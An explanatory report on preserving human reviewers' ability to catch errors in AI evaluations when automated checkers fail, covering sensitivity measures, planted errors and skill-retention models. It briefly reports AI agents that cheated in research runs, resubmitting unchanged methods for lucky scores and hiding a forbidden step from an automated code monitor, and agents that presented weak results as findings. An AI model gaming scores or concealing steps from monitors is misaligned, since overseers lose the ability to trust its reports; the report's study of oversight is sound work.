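| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; approving related actions as a batch | Someone has to know in advance which actions matter |
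| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same; planting known errors | It puts staff under surveillance, and they may work to the measure |
| Training and exercises | Work with the tool off; learning to notice one's own fatigue | It takes time from other work |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | The next person has to catch up on the case |
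| Role design | Keeping approval away from people who benefit from it; removing output targets | A small team may have nobody independent |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these remedies. They note that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they still work when she is tired. This is a good reason not to rely on friction alone. But most of the remedies would improve current decisions rather than preserve skill, and a rested reviewer who only approves labels may still forget how to diagnose a failed run.

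### The objections, and how well the replies hold

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that people lose skill. Their evidence for skill loss includes self-reports, among them a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, and brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. Reduced brain activity during a task might only mean that the tool was doing some of the work. The paper's slogan also groups fatigue with loss of attention and loss of skill, although a night's sleep can cure fatigue. Two of the three colonoscopy studies found no lasting decline, so "oversight can degrade the overseer"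 would fit the evidence better.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more when it offers them. In Buçinca's experiment, which supports this, people who immediately saw explanations did far worse than people working without AI when the AI's advice was wrong. Better software also can't give a reviewer enough time or stop her manager from rewarding fast approvals.

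The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human intentions that nobody will need to watch them closely. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't produce such alignment if raters prefer fluent, agreeable answers. This reply is convincing as long as developers can't show that a system is safe without human checks. However, they add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which weakens the feedback loop the paper describes. If human approvals play a smaller part in training, a tired overseer's approvals will do less damage to it, though she will still miss faults in the work she checks.

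## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers can do unaided?

Even if a company schedules unaided practice and redesigns its AI tools, it may not know whether its reviewers can find faults when the automated checker is off. Gan and Gan define verification capacity as how well an organisation's staff can detect a specified kind of error without the usual checker. The records companies already keep are poor evidence of this capacity.

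Reviewers can get excellent results with a checker on even if they have very little unaided skill. In a simulation by Gan and Gan that uses invented figures, an organisation with the best of three checkers detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The organisation with the best checker has stopped giving its staff routine practice because the checker leaves them so little to add.

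Training records aren't much better, since two reviewers can sit through the same ten hours of training and learn very different amounts. Asking reviewers how good they are doesn't work well either. The pupils who learned less with an open chatbot didn't notice, and most of the medical students in an earlier study overrated themselves.

### A test with the checker off

Gan and Gan propose a test in which the organisation first names an error specific enough to score, such as "the harness ended a run early and recorded it as a failure" rather than "problems with the evaluation". The organisation also decides what reviewers would still have if the checker went down, such as the raw logs and the harness code, and how soon they would have to reach a verdict.

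The organisation then needs new test cases, with answers settled by people who won't take the test. Someone has to verify the clean cases as carefully as the faulty ones, because a reviewer who spots a real fault in a supposedly clean transcript would otherwise lose marks for it. The cases should also resemble what reviewers would face when the checker fails. If the checker is likely to fail because a new model behaves in unfamiliar ways, a test on last year's transcripts will be too easy.

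Each reviewer judges some cases with the AI checker and some without it. No reviewer should see the same case twice, so the organisation could split the cases into two sets and give half the reviewers the checker for set A and the other half the checker for set B. It counts false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who flagged every transcript would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Combining hits and false alarms

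The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two counts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases she flags. The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the average. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

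In the model behind the formula, each transcript seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and she flags those above some threshold. Faulty transcripts seem more suspicious on average than clean ones, and d′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. If she lowers her threshold, she finds more faults and raises more false alarms, but in theory her d′ stays the same. A d′ of 0 means she flags faulty and clean transcripts equally often.

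Suppose a reviewer takes an unaided test with 100 faulty and 100 clean transcripts, and another six months later with new cases.

| Unaided test | Faulty transcripts found | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged | d′ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| Six months later | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.53 | 0.21 |

The first score is 0.524 − (−1.282), or about 1.81. A colleague who found 85 faults but wrongly flagged 30 clean transcripts would score only 1.56. She finds more faults mostly because she flags more transcripts overall.

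Even d′ depends partly on a reviewer's threshold. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked airport screeners to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who flagged more bags as a result, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for weapons they knew from training. They had probably not become worse at the task, since they took longer over each bag and looked at the weapons about as often as before. The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among faulty cases as among clean ones, but it may vary more among faulty cases because some faults are obvious and others subtle.

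Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which gives false alarms less weight. The choice of measure can change whether a reviewer appears to have improved. If the reviewer went from 60 finds and 10 false alarms to 70 finds and 20 false alarms, her d′ would fall from 1.53 to 1.37, but her d<sub>a</sub>, with the weight Sterchi and colleagues suggest, would rise from 1.13 to 1.20. In the table her false alarms stayed at 10, so both measures would fall. Nobody knows whether the weight that suits baggage also suits transcripts, but a team could estimate the right weight for transcripts by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict.

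### Whether the fall is real

The reviewer's d′ fell by 0.27, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.30, so the two scores are not enough to show that she lost skill. If her ability hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the manager would need about 1,000 faulty and 1,000 clean transcripts at each test. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person a month of full-time work. Few employers would agree to this, so tracking one reviewer's skill every six months is mostly impractical.

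Pooling reviewers' results is more realistic. If ten reviewers each take the original test of 200 cases, their average change is measured about as precisely as one person's change on 2,000 cases, provided they change by similar amounts. Testing a team of five would detect an average fall of 0.27 only about half the time, so small teams would have to combine their results with those of other teams. Half the reviewers should take the two sets of cases in the opposite order, because otherwise a harder second set would make the whole team seem to have got worse. Pooled results can show that a team has lost skill, but not which members have.

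Adding clean cases also makes the estimate of d′ more precise, and clean cases may be easier to find than faulty ones. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the number of clean cases from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

Longer intervals between tests give a loss of skill more time to grow. If the reviewer found only 50 faults after a year, her d′ would have fallen by 0.52, a drop that would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. But her manager would not learn of the loss until the end of that year.

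Noise can also make skills seem to fade faster than they do, because a reviewer who did well on the first test partly by luck will probably do worse on the second. Gan and Gan suggest scoring two halves of each set of cases separately and using one half to correct for errors in the other. They also suggest recording how much unaided work each person does between tests, to estimate how much skill survives without practice and how much practice restores.

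According to Gan and Gan's figures, a single test of 200 cases is still enough to distinguish staff who find half the errors from staff who find 90%, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers without the checker probably needs to make this cruder distinction first.

### How much the checker adds

Testing people with and without the checker also shows how much they gain from it. In Gan and Gan's model, the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add up, so subtracting the unaided d′² from the assisted d′² gives the checker's contribution.

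Suppose that at the time of the first test the same reviewer also judges 200 other cases with the checker on, finds 90 of the 100 faults and again raises 10 false alarms. Her d′ is 2.56, so her d′² is 6.57. Her d′² without the checker was 3.26, so the checker adds 3.31.

The organisation can then score the checker alone. If it finds 80 faults and raises 10 false alarms, its d′² is 4.51, more than the 3.31 it added to hers. The gap may arise because she defers to the checker when she shouldn't, or because the two notice the same faults. Gan and Gan point out that some of it may also arise because a simple flag doesn't show how suspicious the checker was. Each score is based on only 200 cases, so this gap could easily be chance. The gap also makes little difference to the raw counts, since a reviewer who used all of the checker's evidence would find about 93 faults instead of 90.

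Regularly scoring the checker on new cases from current work also helps detect a decline that reviewers would otherwise be unlikely to notice. If its d′ falls, it has begun to miss things, perhaps because the newest model fails in ways the checker wasn't built to recognise.

### False weapons in real luggage

These tests need hundreds of known faults, far more than most teams will find by accident. A planted error is a fault that someone places in otherwise verified material to see whether reviewers find it. Software testers have planted faults since at least the 1970s, but the best-studied use is in airport security.

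Real bombs and guns almost never appear in cabin baggage, so screeners could work for years without learning whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. It also gives employers a continuous record of how many of the inserted weapons each screener finds. Under European rules, a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

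The images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from one airport. After allowing for how they chose the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, because the weapon seemed to float or pass through another object, or because no terrorist would have put it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images with weapons among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for those with weapons inside bags.

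Screeners at that airport found 88% of the false threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. The scores are still useful for comparing people, because screeners who do better on false threats also do better on a separate certification test. An oversight team should likewise treat its scores as better evidence of who needs practice than of how many real faults it would catch.

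### Why people miss rare faults

One reason to plant threats is that people often miss things they rarely see. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

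Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (by an average of 1.80 standard deviations), but they didn't seem to become worse at telling targets from harmless objects (d′ showed no reliable change). Small studies found larger shifts in willingness than big ones, so the average may be too high, but the shift appeared so consistently that it is very likely real. People may also look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

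This matters for the reviewer's test because half of its transcripts were faulty, a far higher share than at work. Suppose she becomes more cautious at work and wrongly flags only 1% of clean transcripts. With the same d′ of 1.81, she would find about 30% of the faults, rather than the 70% she found in the test. The test measures her ability to tell faulty transcripts from clean ones reasonably well, but greatly overestimates the share of faults she would catch at work. Nearly all of this research used visual searches that last seconds, so the effect could be smaller for someone who spends several minutes reading a transcript.

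The mix of cases should also stay the same from one test to the next. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of judgements about skin lesions, describes how the cases people have just seen influence what they report next. A reviewer who has spent the morning on flagged transcripts, many of them faulty, may be quicker to flag another than a colleague who has been reading ordinary ones.

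### Whether planted errors improve detection

Planting more targets counteracts the effect of rarity to some extent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms.

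Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that people catch more rare targets when extra ones are planted in their work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms.

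In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that Becker and colleagues planted most often, which may explain the result. If a manager plants only truncated runs, reviewers will probably get better at noticing them but may be no more likely to notice a dropped network connection.

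Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback itself. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received feedback after every case became even more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. This evidence comes from comparing different studies, so it is only suggestive, but it gives teams a reason to tell reviewers promptly about the planted errors they missed without also confirming every clean transcript they passed.

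Planted cases may also be no better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A team that can assign two independent reviewers to an important evaluation shouldn't replace one of them with planted errors.

### Planting errors in evaluations

In AI research, Gan and Gan suggest planting faults such as a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test or test data that has leaked into a model's training data. They also see a use for this in AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if the models may be working against their users. In some control schemes, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious work for people to audit, and researchers calculate the scheme's safety by assuming that the auditor will recognise an attack. Researchers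 already create attacks to test these schemes, so they could score the human auditors on the same attacks instead of assuming that the auditors are perfect.

Planted errors measure a reviewer's unaided skill only if the checker is turned off. If it is on, they measure how well the reviewer and the checker perform together, which is also worth knowing. Planting an error in a transcript that the checker has passed is particularly useful, because it shows whether the reviewer looks for errors the checker didn't flag.

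Someone outside the review needs to keep a list of the errors planted to test the reviewers, and remove those errors before anyone calculates a result. Otherwise, they could end up in the evidence for releasing a model.

A planted-error test covers only the kinds of fault that its designers thought to plant. In Sterchi and colleagues' experiment, screeners found 79% of the weapons they knew from training but only 58% of new ones, with a false-alarm rate of 9% in both cases. Some of the new weapons may have been harder to see, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a test that uses only familiar faults will overstate reviewers' ability. Some of the planted errors should therefore be of kinds that reviewers have not seen in training.

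Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of planted errors, as some screeners do with false weapons. If one person or one AI model writes all the errors, they will probably be worded or placed in similar ways. Copying errors from real past evaluations reduces this risk. A team could check by asking a colleague to tell planted errors from real ones. If she does much better than chance, the planted ones are too easy to recognise.

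### The costs of monitoring people

Frequent testing can make people feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. Some pilots avoid flying by hand because their airline monitors them, and reviewers might likewise avoid difficult evaluations. They might also flag everything doubtful to protect their scores, or hide their uncertainty from the manager who sets the tests.

Individual scores are also too noisy to be a fair basis for punishing people. Suppose each of five reviewers finds 80% of planted errors on average and is given ten each quarter. Each has a 12% chance of finding six or fewer in a given quarter, so in nearly half of all quarters at least one of them would appear to be failing even though nobody had got worse.

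Airports can justify taking a screener off duty after low scores because a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people and screeners see so many fake threats that their scores are fairly reliable. An oversight team has far fewer cases, so it would do better to tell staff in advance that it plants errors, report results for the whole team, and use each reviewer's misses to choose their next exercises. If one reviewer scores very low, a longer test would be a fairer next step than a reprimand. Realistic errors also matter, because Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to find the system more motivating when they think its scores are valid.

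### A trial that could identify the cause

Repeated tests can show that a team's skill has fallen, but not that the checker caused the fall. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same limitation. Observing how people perform when the checker breaks down wouldn't establish the cause either, because a software change might both disable the checker and make the work harder.

Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to different teams at different times, in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design. For example, twelve teams could form four groups, with one group getting the checker at the start and another every three months. Just before the last group gets it, the first has used it for nine months. Both groups are working on the same new models that month, so a difference in their unaided scores is much harder to attribute to anything but the checker.

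Every team would take an unaided test before the first group starts using the checker, then again at intervals. Teams that work closely together should get the checker at the same time, since colleagues who have it might otherwise do some of the work for those who don't. The researchers would record how much each team relies on the checker and how much unaided work and training its members do. They could separately choose some teams at random for extra practice, to find out whether it prevents a decline.

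Gan and Gan don't assume that skill will fall. If unaided scores hold steady while practice drops, people may not lose this particular skill quickly. If modest training keeps scores up, an organisation could rely on the checker without losing much.

The trial would be difficult to run. Twelve comparable teams may be more than any one developer has, and each team would need enough reviewers and cases to distinguish a real effect from noise in the scores. Most oversight staff already use AI tools, so it is too late to test their skills before they started. But companies often replace their checkers, and they could introduce the next one to teams in random order with little extra work. That would show whether a better checker weakens skill more than the one before it, but not how much skill reviewers had already lost.

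## Which skills are worth keeping, and how much of them?

A test taken without AI tools can show how much skill a team has, but the team still has to decide which skills it needs and how much to practice them. Practice takes time from other work, and AI tools now do parts of the job so well that some old skills may not be worth maintaining.

### Whether a checker must be able to do the work

If people can judge work they couldn't have produced, reviewers could stop writing test code and practise only checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates these two kinds of task. Execution means producing a first version of something, such as code, a report or an estimate. Evaluation means deciding whether it is correct and fit for use. Gan, who also co-wrote the work on verification capacity, had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations,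 for how much execution each involves.

Proofreaders, sports officials, underwriters and financial examiners scored relatively high on evaluation, so people can make a living mostly by judging. But the scores describe what people do at work, not how they learned to do it, and many referees presumably learned by playing. The line between execution and evaluation is also blurred. When four people scored 200 of the descriptions by hand, their scores differed by an average of 24 points between any two people, on a 100-point scale. A reviewer's job mixes both kinds of task. To confirm that a ten-minute limit caused nine failures, for example, she has to change the limit and rerun the test.

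Gan suspects that people acquire judgement by doing the work, making mistakes and learning what a correct result requires. If so, a company that hands all the work to AI can't expect its staff to remain able to evaluate the results. He notes that nobody has tested this prediction.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how people check work they didn't do, based on interviews with 17 developers who supervise coding agents. One said of the agent's code that "my understanding of it is very surface level", and had needed quite a while to change a font size. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, because test results are quicker to read than code. One argued that developers could ignore the code if people took full responsibility for the tests.

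Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Reviewing every line does little to catch errors if the reviewer can't recognise them. This developer lacked the skill to judge the code, whereas the developer in the font size example probably lacked only familiarity with that program.

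The interviews can't show how many faults either developer missed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the tasks were small. Still, other work on coding agents describes similar problems. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) lists "manual fix" as a stage of supervising an agent, because developers reviewing its work sometimes end up correcting it themselves.

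A checker therefore probably needs to have learned to do the work, and to still be able to do enough of it to follow up a suspicion. She doesn't need to work as fast as the tool, or to write from memory what she can look up.

### The case for letting skills go

This argument assumes that people will stay better than AI at some part of checking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence so far that people may not. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of California at Berkeley, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and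 got a score on several safety benchmarks.

For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original models' scores and a perfect score.

The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

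AI did much of the checking too. Before each method's code ran, one Claude monitor read it and rejected anything that broke the rules. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. If this approach extends to evaluations, a company could reasonably ask why it should pay people to practise debugging a harness.

Research on calculators gives some reason not to worry about losing skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They think AI might differ because it takes over composing an answer as well as calculating it, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

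The comparison with human researchers is less impressive than it sounds. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI method was the highest scorer of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

For oversight, it matters more that people had already chosen and validated the benchmarks. The researchers picked these problems partly because a benchmark could settle whether a fix worked. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the result depended on somebody choosing a good set. The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a figure that excludes any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step to get past the automated review.

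The study is good evidence that people can stop devising training methods for problems that are already easy to measure, but much weaker evidence that they can stop designing the measurements or looking for concealment.

### The same model on an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that no benchmark could settle. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

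The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent.

However, AI reviewers had already raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the agents used criticism badly than that AI can't find faults. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are reliable either, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

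The human graders had spent months on the same questions, so they had as much practice at the work as anyone could. By contrast, two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This fits the idea that doing the work makes people better judges of it, but nobody compared the graders with other experts on the agents' papers.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The researchers plan to try newer models, which may do better. For now, the two studies suggest that an AI agent can replace much of a person's work when somebody has defined success, but much less when defining success is part of the job.

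### A rough choice of skills

An organisation should ask what would happen if the tool did a task badly. If the mistake would be obvious and do little harm, as with a badly drawn chart, staff can relearn the skill when they need it. But nobody would know when to relearn a skill if the tool's mistakes went unnoticed. The choices in this table are judgements based on that test rather than findings.

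| Skill | How much to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an odd run in raw transcripts | Regular practice | A checker can miss one without any sign that it has failed |
| Finding out why a harness gave a strange result | Regular practice | Programmers who learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's study were weakest at debugging |
| Deciding what a test measures | Regular practice | The agents of Chen and colleagues relied on people to choose good benchmarks |
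| Judging how serious a fault is | Regular practice, with an experienced colleague | The agents of Kirgis and colleagues responded badly to serious criticism |
| Writing test code from scratch | Learn it properly, then use it occasionally | Reviewers need to know how a harness works, but can look up the syntax |
| Drawing charts and writing routine documentation | Little or none | Errors are usually visible and easy to correct |

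A small team might not have time to practise all four skills marked for regular practice. It could divide them among its members, provided that at least two people keep up each skill, in case one of them is on holiday when the checker fails.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan model how much skill an organisation would keep if it weighed the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. Evidence about an error comes from what anyone could notice without special training, what trained staff add, and what the checker adds. Gan and Gan express all three in units of d′², the square of the sensitivity index, so that they add up:

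d′² = 0.25 + staff skill + checker

The share of errors that people find is Φ(d′ − 1.645). The function Φ reverses z, turning a number of standard deviations back into a percentage, and the value 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

We can use these formulas to calculate how many more errors would be found if staff skill rose from 2 to 3. With no checker, detection rises from 44% to 56%, or 12 more errors found in every 100. With a weak checker worth 2.25, it rises from 68% to 76%. With a strong checker worth 16, it rises from 99.57% to 99.69%, or about one more error found in every 1,000.

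The organisation pays for practice until another unit of skill would cost more than the errors it prevents. It reaches that point much sooner when it has a strong checker. Skill fades by 15% a period in the simulation, so an organisation that pays for less practice ends up with less skill. The table shows where three organisations end up after their checkers have worked for a long time without interruption.

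| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Errors found with the checker on | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle (6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best (16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would find about 13% of errors, and staff at the organisation with the best checker do not do much better when the checker fails. They still get a little training, because the first hours cost less than doing routine work by hand. Once the checker is down, the organisation starts to rebuild their skill and nearly catches up within ten periods.

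Managers in this model count all the harm from missed errors, and on average their choice works out well. Over a long history that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. The organisation with the best checker does worse only when the checker is down, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0% for the other.

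The value of staff skill also depends on how long failures last. In the simulation, checkers are unavailable 20% of the time, usually in long stretches. With the middle checker, the first unit of staff skill is worth 4.38 during a failure and 1.98 while the checker works, in the model's units of harm avoided. If failures were just as common but came and went at random, it would be worth 2.46 at all times. A manager therefore can't work out how much skill to keep from a supplier's promise of 80% availability alone.

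### When the result reverses

The simulation's figures are invented, and even the direction of its result depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that human skill is useful while the checker is working. If it were useful only after the checker failed, an organisation would have reason to keep less skill if the checker failed less often, but not if it became more accurate.

Another assumption is that people and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by producing a detailed analysis that only an expert can interpret. An organisation could look for this in its test results. If the checker raises d′² more for skilled reviewers than for unskilled ones, better tools may be a reason to train people more.

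The result can also reverse when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 1%, staff skill is 0.25, and there is no checker. One more unit of skill lets staff find about 8 more errors in every 100. If they also have a very weak checker worth 1, the same extra skill lets them find about 9 more. With such a strict limit, a little evidence is rarely enough to justify a flag, so staff skill and the checker each make the other more useful.

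In the model, this can happen only when the false-alarm limit is below 2.28% and people and the checker together find fewer than half of the errors. If the checker finds at least half of them without trained staff, improving it further reduces the incentive to keep skill. Most organisations that rely heavily on a checker have probably bought one at least that good, so a strict limit on false alarms is unlikely to preserve their incentive to keep skill.

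### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to retrain its staff if the checker fails, but training takes time, and their skill may keep fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give a rule for how much skill the staff must have at the start to cover this delay.

Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, and 90% of skill remains after each period. If training begins when the checker fails, it doesn't help until four periods later, so existing staff have to cover the current decision and the next three.

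| Decision | Skill, starting at 1 | Skill, starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

Skill fades three times before the fourth decision, so the organisation must begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the organisation must begin with 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the required level. At the same rate of loss, a lag of twelve periods would raise this to about 3.2 times, so shortening the training could save a lot of practice.

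Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If new staff will add 0.2 in time for the third decision, the organisation can start with 1.125 instead of 1.372.

Skill levels are easier to judge as detection rates. The staff in Gan and Gan's simulation need a skill level of 2.46 to find half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. At 1.372 times that level, or 3.37, they would find about 60%. A team that must still find half of the errors at the fourth decision should therefore be able to find about 60% when the checker fails.

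Nobody has measured how fast reviewers lose skill, so the 90% figure is a guess. If a period is a month, the figure is close to the rate at which people in Tatel and Ackerman's data lost accuracy on movement skills, although they measured the loss on a different scale. The rule may also require too much, because reviewers who work without a checker during a failure are practising, and their skill might hold steady or improve. But the rule still shows when a promise to retrain reviewers is inadequate, since a course that starts after the checker fails can't improve decisions made before the course takes effect.

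### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

The organisations in the simulation minimise the sum of their spending on practice and training and the average harm from missed errors. An organisation could instead set a minimum, for example that staff must find at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. The two aims can require very different amounts of skill, because rare checker failures add little to the average harm, but staff must meet the minimum every time one happens.

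In the simulation, this minimum adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the 1.203 for an organisation with the middle checker. Buying the best checker and spending part of the savings on human skill is therefore better than choosing a worse checker to keep people in practice.

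A minimum is practical because nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail. A company may use a checker for a year without seeing it fail, but that is weak evidence about the next year. A minimum also works better if errors are more common while the checker is failing, as they may be when a new model arrives.

Minimising expected cost makes more sense for errors that do little damage, such as a mislabelled chart. For faults that could lead a company to release a dangerous model, requiring a minimum level of skill seems worth a 15% higher expected cost, though the real increase could be much larger or smaller than in the simulation.

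Organisations may also keep too little skill because other people suffer most of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 rather than 2.46, and its staff find 23% of errors rather than 50% when the checker first fails. An AI developer might be in this position, because many of the people harmed by a faulty evaluation would be outside the company. Making it liable for the damage would help, but even a company that pays for all the harm might not choose to meet the minimum.

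### Other ways to cover a failed checker

Gan and Gan list several forms of protection besides human skill that could reduce how much skill an organisation needs, in some cases to zero.

A second checker can take over if it still works when the first one fails and doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt more confident when two agents agreed, but agreement is weak evidence that the agents are right if both learned the same mistake.

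The organisation can also delay its decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts. Delay works only if managers are willing to postpone a release, which a company under commercial pressure may be reluctant to do. Staff who monitor AI agents may be able to pause them until the checker returns.

Finally, reviewers can accept more false alarms. If staff at the organisation with the best checker raise their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% when the checker fails, they find 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. To find 90% of errors, staff would need a skill level of 8.31 at the 5% rate but only 4.26 at the 20% rate. The higher rate creates extra work, because staff would wrongly flag 200 of every 1,000 sound transcripts instead of 50, and somebody would have to investigate them.

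All these measures, like the reserve rule, depend on someone noticing that the checker has failed, and regular tests of the checker will reveal only some silent failures. A good backup plan therefore justifies keeping fewer people ready to take over the whole job, but not giving up reading raw transcripts while the checker appears to be working.

### Who pays for practice

Practice lowers an employer's output now, and the employee who gains the skill may leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this problem for workers who are less productive than an AI system but must take over when it fails. The company chooses how much work to give each worker, and giving her more lowers output today but increases her skill later.

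The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers in a competitive market won't pay for training that is equally useful at other companies. Once trained, a worker can get a higher wage elsewhere, so the company that trained her has to match it and never recovers the cost. Workers therefore pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

Singh and colleagues find that when companies offer similar pay and compete through the skills a job teaches, worker mobility reduces the practice that companies provide if workers care little about those skills when choosing a job. If workers care a lot, a company may offer more practice to attract them. Two identical companies can also end up with different policies, with one investing in skill and the other hiring workers its rival helped to train.

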